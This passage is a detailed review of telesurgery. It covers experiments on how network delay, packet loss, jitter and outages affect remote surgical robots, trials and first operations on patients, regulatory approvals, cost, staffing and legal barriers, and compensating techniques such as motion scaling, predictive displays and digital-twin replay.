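Two experiments from 2026 separate the effects of a poor link on the surgeon's commands from its effects on the feedback the surgeon receives. Zhang and colleagues, who built the simulated surgical robot that adds up small changes in position, degraded only the commands. Fifteen graduate engineering students used the robot to lift six pegs one at a time, pass each from one instrument to the other in mid-air and set it down on a matching pole. Each student did 12 trials in random order: three over a good link and one at each of three severities of packet loss, delay and outage.

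In the outage trials, the link failed completely for up to a few seconds at a time. The table gives the average time per peg, the share of pegs placed successfully, and the number of recoverable errors (repeated attempts, drops, collisions, and instruments leaving the view) in each set of about 90 pegs.

| Command link | Time per peg (s) | Success | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good link (average of three sets) | 22.1 | 99.6% | 14 |
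| 10% of packets lost | 24.4 | 93.2% | 28 |
| 30% of packets lost | 26.6 | 97.8% | 27 |
| 50% of packets lost | 36.2 | 95.5% | 34 |
| 100 ms average delay | 27.1 | 95.6% | 20 |
| 300 ms average delay | 34.1 | 92.2% | 47 |
| 500 ms average delay | 47.9 | 92.2% | 75 |
| Outages, 10% of the time | 28.9 | 100% | 17 |
| Outages, 30% of the time | 47.4 | 95.5% | 67 |
| Outages, 50% of the time | 64.3 | 97.7% | 37 |

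The extra time caused by delay was fairly close to what move-and-wait predicts. For each peg, it equaled 50 delays at 100 ms, 40 at 300 ms and 52 at 500 ms, as if the students had stopped to wait 40 to 50 times, though in practice many just moved more slowly. The long reaches slowed the most, as Fitts' law would suggest. At 500 ms, the reach to pick up each peg took 14.4 seconds on average instead of 6.0, and the approach for the handover took 12.9 instead of 5.6, while most of the short actions gained about a second or less. Around 70% of all collisions happened during the handover approach, when the two instruments were closest.

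Losing half the packets harmed performance surprisingly little, probably because the console sent commands so often that plenty still arrived. The students compensated with longer hand movements, and they pressed the clutch pedal 23 times per trial instead of 9. The pedal disconnects the controllers so that the user can reposition them.

Short, frequent outages caused more errors than long ones. When the link failed for half a second on average and then recovered for at least a second, the students made 67 errors, compared with 37 when the failures lasted twice as long. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to unpredictability. They also saw students make small test movements to find out whether the link had recovered.

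Success rates hardly tracked the severity of the link problems. People who knew that the link was bad took more care, and with about 90 pegs per condition, a few dropped pegs change the percentage noticeably. One student accounted for three of the six failures at 10% packet loss. The time and error columns are more informative.

### Damage to the picture

Deng and colleagues instead degraded the video and left the commands intact. Fifteen trained operators had 300 seconds to place four objects on pegs with a robot arm, and each made five attempts over each of five simulated communication links.

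| Imitated link | Success | Average time when successful (s) | Picture freezes per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | 97% | 80 | 0.0 |
| Urban 5G | 79% | 117 | 1.1 |
| Low-orbit satellite | 71% | 152 | 3.4 |
| Rural 4G | 35% | 211 | 4.5 |
| Geostationary satellite | 12% | 255 | 5.1 |

The last three links scored nearly the same on a standard measure of picture fidelity, but their success rates ranged from 71% to 12%, so average picture quality predicted little. Over the geostationary link, where the video arrived 600 ms late, 69% of attempts ran out of time. The time limit penalised operators who used move-and-wait, some of whom might have finished with more time. The encoder settings were also the same on every link. A real system would probably compress the video more on a 5 Mbps line, so the rural 4G result may be worse than necessary.

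*Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best separates the effects of individual network faults. Eight clinicians who treat blood vessels through catheters and eight engineering students used a robot to steer a guidewire, the thin wire that leads a catheter, from the aorta into one of two neck arteries in a transparent model. They made 480 attempts under 15 network conditions, some of which changed only one fault.

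Delay had the least effect, with 30 of 32 attempts succeeding at both 15 ms and 300 ms each way. The longer delay added 9.5 seconds to an average time of 63.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant, and participants' confidence stayed at 6 out of 7. An earlier experiment cited by Chen and colleagues also found that adding up to 1,000 ms of delay did not significantly change the time needed to steer a coronary guidewire. Delay may matter less for guidewires than for other instruments because the vessel guides the wire, and friction makes the tip lag behind the operator's hand even without a network.

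With 5% of packets missing, 28 of 32 attempts still succeeded, but all eight clinicians called the condition unacceptable and their confidence fell to 3. Reducing the capacity from 40 Mbps to 30 Mbps, which only just matched the video's rate, caused 4.5% packet loss and lowered the typical picture rating from 4 out of 5 to 1. In preliminary tests at 25 Mbps, the picture froze so badly that nobody could complete the task. Across all conditions, the clinicians' judgements of acceptability correlated more strongly with picture quality (0.78 on average) than with perceived delay (0.61).

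Network faults also made one another worse. Chen and colleagues simulated a geostationary satellite link with 30 Mbps of capacity, 250 ms of delay each way and 20 ms of jitter. Packet loss was set to 1%, but the video lost 5.4% of its packets, more than in the condition set to 5% loss. The success rate fell to 78%, and errors rose from 0.6 per attempt on the best link to 1.9. None of the clinicians considered the simulated satellite link acceptable.

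These results qualify the claim that poor links favour supervised robots. Delay especially impairs manual control, but poor video also makes it harder for a supervisor to notice that a robot is about to tear something. If poor video is the usual problem at remote sites, remote supervision loses part of its advantage over manual control.

### Twenty-six operations on cadavers

*Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, by Merchant, Bianco and colleagues, reports the cadaver experiments behind the US Navy's plan for telesurgery aboard ships. The boldest recent claim for controlling surgical robots by hand over satellite links comes from these experiments. Bartlett, who leads the project, told UIC Today that the Navy wants to prepare for casualties in the South China Sea, where only a satellite could carry the connection. The Office of Naval Research has provided $9 million.

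Surgeons in Chicago operated on cadavers in Bethesda, Maryland, and surgeons in Bethesda on cadavers in Chicago, over 1,096 km of fibre. They used a modified Mira, a robot made by the American company Virtual Incision. To imitate a satellite, the team added up to 300 ms of delay electronically:

total latency = 50 ms (robot) + 28 ms (network) + 0 to 300 ms (added) = 78 to 378 ms

Four surgeons performed 12 gallbladder removals and 14 dissections of the right side of the colon without rejoining the bowel. A senior surgeon scored each operation, and the scores stayed between 4 and 5 out of 5 at every latency. Neither the scores nor the surgeons' reported workload changed significantly as latency rose. Gallbladder operations did not take longer at higher latencies, and colon operations became faster (p = 0.005).

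The faster work at longer delays most likely came from practice, since delay itself does not make surgeons faster. Merchant and colleagues report that each surgeon adapted quickly "to increasing latency". If the longer delays came later in the study, learning would have hidden part of their effect on performance. Korte and colleagues had found a strong learning effect in their own experiment and randomised the order of delays to reduce it.

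The study was also small. Four surgeons averaged six or seven operations each, and their general surgical experience significantly affected operating time. Differences between surgeons and between cadavers could easily mask a moderate effect of delay. The study supports the conclusion that experienced surgeons can dissect with a delay of 378 ms, but it is much weaker evidence that the delay has no effect on their performance.

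In *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, an abstract of the same study for the American Surgical Association, Bartlett, Bianco and colleagues (2026) also report one bile duct injury, which they attribute to a poorly preserved cadaver and not to an error in dissection. A single injury is too little evidence to tell whether delay contributed. They also acknowledge that the experiment left out the time a surgeon would need to control bleeding in a living patient. Controlling bleeding may take up most of the operation on a wounded sailor, and it is the task for which move-and-wait works worst. The co-authors include employees of Virtual Incision and of Sovato, which supplied the connection.

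The team says the tolerance it found was significantly greater than earlier reports had indicated. It exceeds the 100 ms from Japan and the 320 ms from the animal series, but the Canadian researchers had already accepted about 600 ms. Bartlett told UIC Today that the often-quoted maximum of 150 ms is conjecture and that nobody had done real experiments. His criticism of the figure is reasonable, but Nankaku and colleagues had done real experiments, and so had the researchers who operated on animals.

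### Why the limits disagree

In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, a letter to a medical journal, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) asked whether claims about latency had become over-optimistic. The letter appeared in March, a month before Bartlett's team presented its results, and contained no new data. They consider delays under 200 ms ideal and 200–320 ms manageable with a well-optimised system, and they doubt that longer delays are clinically valid. More broadly, they complain that enthusiasts neglect how much networks vary, and that software meant to compensate for delay has had little testing.

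On delay alone, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Of the delays tested in the cadaver study, only those between 320 and 378 ms fall outside the letter's manageable range. Bartlett and colleagues expect a low-orbit satellite to add about 100 ms, which would make the total roughly 180 ms, ideal by the letter's standard. The delay over a geostationary link exceeds both the letter's manageable range and the longest delay tested in the cadaver study.

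Some of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as delay. Nankaku and colleagues included the network and video encoding but left out the robot's mechanical delay, which was usually under 100 ms. The cadaver team included the robot and the network but did not list video encoding separately. The simulator studies measured the full time from the hand's movement to the image. The measured delay of the same link could differ by 50 to 100 ms depending on the definition.

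Teams also judge success differently. Chen and colleagues' 5% packet loss looks tolerable when judged by completed attempts, but not by the clinicians' opinion. Nankaku and colleagues relied mainly on the time taken, which rises well before anything goes wrong. Limits based on time therefore tend to be stricter than limits based on completion, though a slower surgeon may still be safe.

The rest comes from differences in the tasks and the people. A surgeon can pause when working on a still cadaver but not on a moving platform, and a bleeding vessel would leave even less room to pause. Experience also helps. When outages filled half the time, the least skilled third of the students Zhang and colleagues tested pressed the clutch 44 times per trial, and the most skilled third pressed it 12 times. The limit could reasonably be higher for experienced surgeons who have practised with delay than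 for a surgeon using a console for the first time, and a military service could require that practice. The randomised trial on patients, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, cannot settle the question because its round-trip delays of 20.1 to 47.5 ms were far below the disputed range.

### Jitter, the least studied fault

Delay has been studied far more than any other fault, and jitter has been studied least. Qureshi and colleagues found fewer studies of jitter than of latency. Nankaku and colleagues held their delay constant, and the fibre line in the cadaver study had 0.03 ms of jitter and lost no packets. Zhang and colleagues used delays that varied randomly above a minimum, which was 406 ms in the longest setting, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of this variation from that of the delay itself.

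Chen and colleagues tested jitter separately, at 20, 50 and 80 ms on top of a delay of 200 ms each way. It had no significant effect on the time to reach the artery, and failures increased only from two to four in 32 attempts. Still, no more than three of the eight clinicians found any of these conditions acceptable. The simulated jitter was also gentle, changing smoothly and never putting packets out of order, whereas delay spikes suddenly when a Starlink connection passes from one satellite to the next.

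This gap matters most for the Navy's plan, because the cadaver team simulated a satellite link's delay but not its unsteadiness. Deng and colleagues' low-orbit link had jitter and bursts of packet loss, and 29% of attempts over it failed. In the worst episodes, more than 85% of displayed frames were repeats of an old picture, though the link recovered within seconds. Operators dropped or lost objects in 15% of attempts. The link's one-way delay was only 30 ms, which is within every limit on delay in this field.

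## Remote operations on patients and the networks they used

Surgeons who operate remotely on patients have mostly used far better links than these, usually dedicated fibre or a fast commercial network. Another surgeon usually stood by in the patient's operating room.

### The 2001 operation and the slow years after it

According to Nankaku and colleagues, the surgeon in the New York–Strasbourg gallbladder operation of September 2001 worked over a private line. The robot was Zeus, made by the American company Computer Motion. *Remote Robotic Technology in Minimally Invasive Spinal Surgery* reports an operating time of 54 minutes and no complications. The same review describes a 2001 procedure in which a surgeon in Baltimore used a robot to place a needle in the kidney of a patient in Rome. The connection was an ordinary telephone line, and nobody recorded the delay.

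In 2003, Canadian surgeons reported 21 remote operations between a university in Hamilton and a general hospital in North Bay, in northern Ontario. They also used Zeus, over a private network with a round-trip delay of 135–140 ms, and reported no major complications during surgery.

Progress then slowed. *History of telemedicine* records that Intuitive bought Computer Motion and that the Zeus line ended in 2003. The da Vinci was the only complete teleoperated surgical robot with US approval until 2017. Moschovas, Saikali and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Telesurgery Connectivity Between North and South America*, attribute the slow adoption to technological limits and economic constraints. Poor networks were probably part of the problem, but the Canadian network had been good enough for 21 operations, so the loss of Zeus may explain the slowdown at least as well.

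### A randomised trial in China

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, published in the BMJ in January 2026, reported the first randomised trial of telesurgery. Between December 2023 and April 2024, surgeons at five Chinese hospitals removed kidney tumours or cancerous prostates. The team screened 381 patients and enrolled 72. Software randomly assigned half to telesurgery and half to robotic surgery by a surgeon on site, and the patients did not know which they had received. The team excluded people with severe heart disease or a body mass index above 30. Every surgeon had already completed more than 500 robotic operations.

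In every remote operation, either a surgeon in Beijing operated on a patient in one of four other cities, or a surgeon in one of those cities operated on a patient in Beijing. The system used two dedicated 60 Mbps lines, one from China Telecom and one from China Unicom. The table compares the measured round-trip times with the shortest possible for light in a straight fibre.

| City linked to Beijing | Distance (km) | Theoretical minimum (ms) | Measured mean (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) |
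|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hefei | 1,000 | 10 | 20.1 | 0.06 |
| Harbin | about 1,300 | 13 | 22.8 | 0.05 |
| Hangzhou | about 1,300 | 13 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Urumqi | 2,800 | 27 | 47.5 | 0.08 |

Harbin and Hangzhou are about equally far from Beijing, so the difference between them must come from the cable's route or the equipment along it. Delay barely varied on any line except Hangzhou's. Each route lost an average of 0 to 1.5 video frames per operation. A two-hour operation at 25 frames a second has 180,000 frames.

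Nine patients withdrew before surgery. They lacked confidence in Chinese-made robots and in telesurgery, and most of them chose an operation with a da Vinci instead. The other 63 had these results:

| Outcome | Telesurgery (32 patients) | Local robotic surgery (31 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful operations | 32 | 30 |
| Median operating time (minutes) | 151.5 | 135 |
| Median blood loss (mL) | 50 | 50 |
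| Cancer cells at the edge of the removed tissue | 3% | 16% |
| Surgeon's median workload score (lower is easier) | 29 | 48 |
| Serious complications | 1 | 0 |

The difference in operating time could easily be due to chance. Cancer cells were found at the edge of the removed tissue less often after telesurgery, but this result rests on six patients, and the team says it needs further research. Surgeons rated the workload lower when operating from another city, for no obvious reason. They knew which kind of operation they were rating, and the team suspects that this biased their answers. The one serious complication was a heart attack, which the team did not consider directly related to the surgery.

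The only failure was in the local group, where a piece of equipment crushed one of the robot's cables before the anaesthetic. The manufacturer supplied a new cable two days later, and the patient had a successful operation the day after that.

### What the trial's margin permits

The team wanted to know whether telesurgery was non-inferior, meaning no worse than local surgery by more than an agreed margin. They set the margin at 0.1, so telesurgery would pass if

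probability of success with telesurgery − probability of success with local surgery > −0.1

held across the whole 95% credible interval, the range in which the true difference lies with 95% probability according to the statistical model. For the main analysis, the statisticians estimated the results of the nine patients who had withdrawn, which gave 36 successes out of 36 for telesurgery and 34 out of 36 for local surgery. After adjusting for differences between surgeons, they put the difference at 0.02 in favour of telesurgery, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.15. Telesurgery therefore passed.

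A margin of 0.1 is generous. The team had expected about 98% of operations to succeed in both groups. If local surgery had failed in 2 patients out of 100, telesurgery could have failed in almost 12 and still have been non-inferior. However, an operation could count as a failure without injuring the patient. To succeed, it had to follow the planned steps, cause no obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, need no change of method and not be postponed because of a malfunction. If the remote surgeon had handed control to the local one, that would have been a failure even if the patient was unharmed. The team expected most telesurgery failures to be of this kind.

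The clinicians and engineers had no earlier trial to take a margin from, so they agreed on one through discussion. They also looked at clinical reports on the da Vinci from different stages of its development, in which success rates ranged from 79.2% to 96.5%.

The result was much better than the margin required, but the trial was too small to rule out occasional failures. Even with no failures in 32 remote operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

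The surgical team judged whether each operation had succeeded, knowing which were remote. The criteria were fixed in advance, and others can check the decisions against video recordings. One criterion, whether a local surgeon took over, is hard to misjudge, but another, "no obvious injury", leaves more room for judgement. Staff of Edge Medical, the Shenzhen company that makes the robot, co-wrote the trial report.

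### The surgeon in the room

Each remote operation had a backup console in the patient's operating room and a local surgeon who could use it to take over, though nobody needed to during the trial. In most of the kidney operations, the surgeon clamped the artery that supplies the kidney, for a median of 16 minutes in the telesurgery group. If both lines had failed during that time, the kidney would have had no blood supply until somebody removed the clamp. Having a surgeon at the backup console would have made this a short interruption rather than an emergency.

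The trial therefore compared two ways of operating in hospitals that already had robotic surgeons. It did not test a poor link or a site without a surgeon. Even the Urumqi line had a round-trip delay of less than 50 ms.

### Blood vessels and strokes

There is much less evidence from patients for robots that steer catheters and guidewires through blood vessels. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Intervention Robots* reviewed the literature up to March 2025 and found 16 studies of procedures at distances over 100 metres. Eight used models of blood vessels, six used animals, and two involved a total of six patients. Five of the patients had coronary procedures at a distance of 32 km with a latency of 53 ms. The sixth had one at 800 km over a commercial 5G network, with a latency of 30 ms. All six procedures succeeded, but the reviewers rated all 16 studies at high risk of bias.

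Three-quarters of the studies used general commercial internet connections, so their equipment may have had lower network requirements than the Chinese trial's. Twelve of the 16 measured latency, but few examined jitter, packet loss or bandwidth consistency. In one set of animal experiments, images took 161 ms to arrive from 18 km away and 163 ms from 1,100 km. The reviewers concluded that the amount of data mattered far more than the distance. They also found that the usual 250 ms limit for coronary work was based on operators' opinions of how smooth the task felt, and that no study had systematically tested how delay affects patients.

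Local staff did much of the work in these procedures. They made the opening into the blood vessel, loaded the devices into the robot and, in some studies, injected the dye that makes vessels visible on X-rays. None of the 16 studies published a standard protocol for a lost connection.

Stroke treatment has the most to gain from remote operation. In a mechanical thrombectomy, a doctor threads a catheter up to the brain and pulls out the clot blocking an artery. The patient loses about 1.9 million brain cells every minute until the blood flows again. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Funding to Develop Remote Endovascular Robotics* (Hodson, 2026) cites an estimate that only 12% of the 335,000 Americans eligible each year receive the treatment, and more than half the US population lives over an hour from a clinic that offers it. The review found only one study of remote thrombectomy. It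 used a silicone model, and the local team had to remove the clot.

In March 2026, the surgeon Vitor Mendes Pereira used a console in Santiago, Panama, to remove a clot from the brain of a man in his late sixties in Panama City, more than 200 km away. He used Iris, a robot made by the Houston company XCath. Fierce Biotech's *XCath completes remote-controlled robotic stroke procedure* reports, citing the company, that the clot came out at the first attempt and that Pereira noticed no lag. The National's *Remote work* (2026) adds that the procedure took about an hour and that the patient fully recovered.

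A neurosurgeon and a robotics technologist were with the patient throughout. The patient was in the capital and the expert in the provinces, but the reverse arrangement would help most people. XCath plans two more remote cases in early 2027, with Pereira in Toronto and the patients about 800 and 4,000 km away. No country had cleared Iris for sale by September 2026, and XCath expects hospitals to use it mainly with the doctor on site.

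XCath has competitors, and Hammerand, who edits the trade magazine *Medical Design & Outsourcing*, counts six developers trying to be first to launch remote stroke systems. At least one project aims for a robot that would perform thrombectomies at a distance without direct human input. According to Hodson, the US health research agency ARPA-H is giving Siemens Healthineers up to $31.1 million over five years to fund it. The stated reason is the shortage of clinics that can do the procedure, not the quality of the connection.

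### Where regulators allow telesurgery

Most of the approvals are for Toumai, a robot made by Shanghai MicroPort MedBot, whose surgeon's console and arms resemble the da Vinci's. In May 2026 a company representative said that 13 countries, including China, Brazil, India and Thailand, had approved it for telesurgery, according to Global Times' *Brazilian president calls China-developed surgical robot ‘incredible’*. By 22 June the company's count had risen to nearly 20 countries and regions.

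MicroPort MedBot announced in a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *图迈腔镜手术机器人远程手术全科室应用获得欧盟CE认证* (2026), that Toumai had become the first telesurgery robot with a CE mark, the certificate a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. The mark covers urology, gynaecology, and general and thoracic surgery, and allows Toumai to be sold in more than 30 European countries. The filing also states that Toumai has been used for over half of the world's telesurgery with robots of its type, and that every operation was completed. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how often a local surgeon had to help.

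Approval allows hospitals to offer telesurgery, but few appear to do so routinely. In early 2026, a surgeon in London removed the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, about 2,400 km away, with a delay of 60 ms. 廖 (2026) called the operation a milestone but "not proof of routine adoption" in *How China is edging toward a robotic surgery hub*. In Belgium, surgeons used Toumai to remove a woman's uterus over a standard network connection between two institutions 20 km apart (*Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*). The operation took 74 minutes, and the mean latency was 20 ms. The remote surgeon felt slightly less in control than usual and found it reassuring to have a standby surgeon present. The only technical complaint was poor sound.

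Some hospitals have gone beyond single cases. West China Hospital in Chengdu opened a remote surgery centre in March 2026 and completed seven operations that month, according to Qazinform's *China's surgical robots serve patients worldwide* (2026). In one, a visiting Polish surgeon operated from Chengdu on a patient in Poland, over 7,000 km away. The connection worked, although the surgeon could presumably have treated the patient in Poland. Saudi Arabia's Seha Virtual Hospital announced a series of 11 remote operations in August 2026, including the removal of a lobe of a lung. In the Philippines, surgeons at two government hospitals 1,380 km apart each operated on a patient at the other hospital, as SunStar's *JBLMGH, CRMC conduct PH's 1st robotic telesurgery* reports. Each operation was a gallbladder removal with the Indian-made SSi Mantra robot and took less than an hour.

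In the United States, telesurgery is still at the research stage. In 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a first human trial of transcontinental telesurgery from the country, according to FlaglerLive's *Historic Telesurgery Connects Central Florida and Angola in Medical Breakthrough*. That June, Vipul Patel, a surgeon near Orlando, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola, more than 11,000 km away, in 90 minutes. After ten such operations, the programme moved to hospitals within the United States. On 25 October 2026, Patel used the Toumai robot to operate on a 66-year-old man at another Florida hospital 56 km away, while the surgeon Marcio Moschovas stood by with a team at the bedside.

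A surgeon removed a cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away in the first reported robotic telesurgery between two US hospitals. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* explains that the FDA permitted the operation under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers study a device on patients but does not approve it for clinical use. Intuitive, which dominates the American market, has been more cautious. In July 2025 it demonstrated telesurgery between the United States and France with its newest da Vinci, but on a tissue model. MPost's *Intuitive Surgical Demonstrates 4,000-Mile Telesurgery Using Da Vinci 5 Robotic System* (2025) describes the software as still investigational.

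### Is the network the main obstacle?

In FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando surgeon performs telerobotic-assisted surgery over 7,000 miles away*, Patel described the link to Angola as "pretty basic", a direct fibre cable from Orlando to Miami, on to Brazil and across the Atlantic. After the Florida operation, he said that connectivity was already available, that robots were getting cheaper, and that the next step was to teach other surgeons, according to WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026).

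Varga and Haidegger make a similar argument about teleoperation in general in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*. They say telesurgery needs a latency below 200 ms, or 300 ms at most, and 8–50 Mbps from the patient's side, which 5G can already supply under favourable conditions. They think the operator is now the main limit, because people at a console struggle to keep track of a remote scene, tire under the mental load and need long training.

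Varga and Haidegger's experiment supports this only weakly. Five people with varying experience used a research version of the da Vinci to guide a loop along a bent wire without touching it, over a link with a round trip below 20 ms. Experience made a large difference even on this fast link, and force feedback helped the experienced users but burdened the novices. However, they never made the link worse, so they could not compare the effect of a poor network with that of a poor operator. They also list unstable force feedback as a remaining problem, but by their own figures force feedback needs a loop faster than 10 ms, so the network is part of that problem.

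The record of operations on patients has a similar weakness because surgeons choose sites with good connections, where the network rarely causes trouble and so looks unimportant. It probably is unimportant between two hospitals in Florida, but at a clinic with 5 Mbps and long delays, it might be the first thing to rule out telesurgery. A better connection alone would not bring telesurgery to that clinic, because several other obstacles would remain.

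One is the price of the robot. *腔镜手术机器人全面纳入省级集采 直观复星CEO刘釜均* (金, 2026) reports that the average price of a robot for keyhole surgery in Chinese public tenders fell by almost a quarter in the first half of 2026, to about 13.3 million yuan (roughly $2 million). These robots are still used in only 0.7% of potentially suitable keyhole operations in China, compared with 21.9% in the United States. Until January 2026, China also had no national rules on how hospitals could charge for robotic surgery, so hospitals could not work out how long a robot would take to pay for itself, and many held back from buying one. The new rules cover both robotic arms and remote surgery. By October several regions had set fees, and Caixin's *多地医保为手术机器人收费立项 全国招投标成交额创新高* (2026) says the industry's bottleneck has moved from technology to commercialisation. In Germany, hospitals cannot claim reimbursement for robot-assisted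 procedures, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robot-assisted surgery in Europe*.

The claim about poor links also depends on whether hospitals can afford a supervised robot. Such a robot needs arms, instruments and cameras much like those of a hand-controlled one, plus the sensors and software that let it work by itself. If a small hospital cannot afford a robot, it makes little difference that one type could work over a slower connection.

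Staffing is a harder problem for telesurgery, because it currently adds people instead of replacing them. The Chengdu centre keeps surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses, network engineers and equipment engineers on call around the clock, and the patient's hospital needs its own team. Zeng Yong, who directs a coronary centre in Beijing, hopes that specialists in big cities will one day treat patients in county hospitals and on islands. In People's Daily's *Medical robots facilitate Beijing Anzhen Hospital's smart transformation*, he says this depends on the local site having the equipment, communications and trained medical staff.

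Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد* cites a study published in September 2026 which found that 1,180 US counties, about 38% of the total and home to 15.1 million people, have no registered general surgeon. If every remote operation needs a local surgeon who can take over, telesurgery can bring a specialist's skill only to places that already have a general surgeon. Supervised robots would avoid this restriction only if they could deal with their own failures, or if those failures were mild enough for a nurse or medic to handle.

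The law in many places is also not ready for remote operations. *Technical and ethical considerations in telesurgery* lists liability, licensing and payment among the matters still needing rules. In Chile, for example, an opinion column, El Mostrador's *Telecirugía* (2026), points out that the 2023 telemedicine law covers consultations and follow-up but not remote operations. If the connection drops and the patient is harmed, the law does not settle whether the remote surgeon, the local team, the clinic, the telecommunications company or the robot's manufacturer is responsible. It also does not provide for foreign specialists to operate from abroad. Better connections would not fix these legal gaps, and a robot that made some of its own movements would make blame harder to assign.

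The column recommends that Chile begin with remote mentoring, in which an expert watches by video and advises a local surgeon who does the operating. Chile is more than 4,000 km long and most of its specialists work in Santiago, so hospitals elsewhere need remote expertise. Mentoring still requires a local surgeon, and the column notes that the mentor's legal responsibility is also unclear. But if the video fails, the surgeon holding the instruments is in the room with the patient.

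## Moving control to the robot as the link gets worse

Engineers have several ways to make surgery possible over a link that is too slow or unreliable for ordinary hand control. The mildest change only how far the instrument moves or what the surgeon sees. Others let the robot fill in missing movements, finish a step, or carry out a whole step that the surgeon names. As the robot does more, the quality of the link matters less, but the software has to correctly identify what the surgeon intends and accurately track where everything is.

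### Motion scaling

In motion scaling, the robot reproduces only a fraction of the surgeon's hand movement. Its inputs are the latest change in hand position and a chosen scale, *s*:

new instrument position = previous instrument position + s × change in hand position

At *s* = 0.2, a hand movement of 10 mm moves the instrument 2 mm. Surgeons use scaling even without delay, because it steadies fine work. Over a slow link, it also shortens the distance that the instrument travels before the surgeon can see where it has gone:

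unseen travel = s × hand speed × delay

If the surgeon's hand moves at 30 mm per second and the delay is 300 ms, scaling the motion by 0.2 cuts the distance the instrument travels before the surgeon sees it move from 9 mm to 1.8 mm. The reduction is smaller if the surgeon moves faster to compensate.

*Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* reports an attempt to find the best scale for each delay. Ten people with no experience of telesurgery used a computer mouse to steer an on-screen instrument from target to target. They tried every combination of four delays, from 0 to 750 ms, and six scales, from 0.1 to 1, in random order. The researchers measured speed with a formula based on Fitts' law. Their measure of error was the distance from the target's centre plus any movement away from the target, which indicates overshoot. They combined the two in a single score:

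score = (1 − w) × speed − w × error

Here *w* is the weight placed on safety. Under delay, scales of 0.4 or less reduced error. The smallest scales slowed people down at delays of up to 500 ms but not at 750 ms, probably because overshooting at full scale wasted so much time. With speed and error weighted equally, scales below 0.5 gave better scores at every delay except zero.

The best scale generally fell as the delay grew, but it differed between people at the same delay, so the researchers fitted a separate model to each person. Starting from the other nine participants' data reduced the number of trials needed from a new user for accurate predictions, so a surgeon might be able to calibrate a console with a short exercise. The best scale also depended on *w*, so somebody has to decide how much speed to give up for a given reduction in error.

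The team then tested peg transfer on a research version of the da Vinci, at delays of 200 and 500 ms and scales from 0.1 to 0.4. Larger scales made people faster but increased the forces on the pegboard and instruments, while delay had no significant effect on force. This test therefore gives little reason to think that small scales reduced force by counteracting delay. The team delayed only the commands, not the video. For the surgeon's own movements, this is much the same as a delayed round trip. But the surgeon would have seen a vessel start to bleed immediately, whereas a real link would delay the video too.

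Scaling also reduces the surgeon's reach. At *s* = 0.1, moving the instrument 50 mm takes 500 mm of hand movement, so the surgeon has to press the clutch pedal and reposition the controllers several times. This suits careful dissection better than reaching a bleeding artery quickly, and scaling doesn't help when the link drops. Its main advantage is that existing robots could adopt it at very little cost and without the changes to surgical workflow that ARCLab associates with semi-automation.

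### Predictive displays

A predictive display leaves the surgeon's movements alone and adds to the picture. It draws a virtual instrument over the delayed video, at the place where the real one should be once the delay has passed. In its simplest form, the calculation is

predicted position = last known position + velocity × delay

At the same speed and delay as before, the instrument would appear twice, with the drawing 9 mm ahead of the video image. The surgeon can stop when the drawing reaches the target, without waiting for the video to catch up.

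*A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* (Wang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024) describes a display of this kind that Richter and colleagues built for the da Vinci in 2019. The display predicts the instrument's position from its velocity and keeps the drawing accurately placed with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that combines predictions with measurements.

Predictions based on velocity are wrong when the hand changes direction. A drawing of the instrument alone also doesn't show the tissue. If a needle pushes tissue ahead of it or slips in the gripper, the surgeon finds out only when the video arrives.

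Some systems deal with this by modelling the whole scene, as *RoboTwin* does with its digital twin. A second model at the patient's side adds protection against the operator's mistakes. Users reported a lower workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* argues that such methods need an accurate model of the environment, and that contact between instruments and tissue is too unpredictable to model accurately. This objection applies much more strongly to a model of the whole scene than to a drawing of the instrument, because engineers know the instrument's shape and only have to line the drawing up with the camera.

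*Robot-assisted surgery in space* (Pantalone, Faini and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers have considered predictive displays for delays of up to 2 seconds. Pantalone and colleagues think this would stretch human abilities to the limit.

### Working through an outage

Neither scaling nor a better picture helps when the link fails completely and the robot halts. The surgeon loses time during the outage and more time resuming the interrupted movement.

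Wang and colleagues let the surgeon carry on. While the link works, the hand controllers drive both the real robot and a digital twin at the console. When the link fails, the real robot stops and the last video frame freezes. The twin's instruments appear on top of the frozen picture, and the surgeon continues with them while the system stores every movement. Once the link returns, the real robot performs the stored movements at double speed. The surgeon keeps working during the replay, which adds new movements to the queue, so catching up takes

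catch-up time = length of outage ÷ (replay speed − 1)

At double speed, the robot needs one second to catch up after a one-second outage. If the link is down more than half the time, the robot never catches up.

Eight engineering students tested the system with a one-handed peg transfer task while the link failed for about 0.8 seconds in every 4. They took 179 seconds on average when the controllers locked during each outage and 137 seconds with the replay, or 23% less. Since the link was down only 20% of the time, the replay probably also spared them the effort of restarting interrupted movements. But it cut the time by less than 4% for two of the eight, and the difference in reported workload was not statistically significant. A technical problem prevented the students from adding movements to the queue during the replay, so the complete design might do better.

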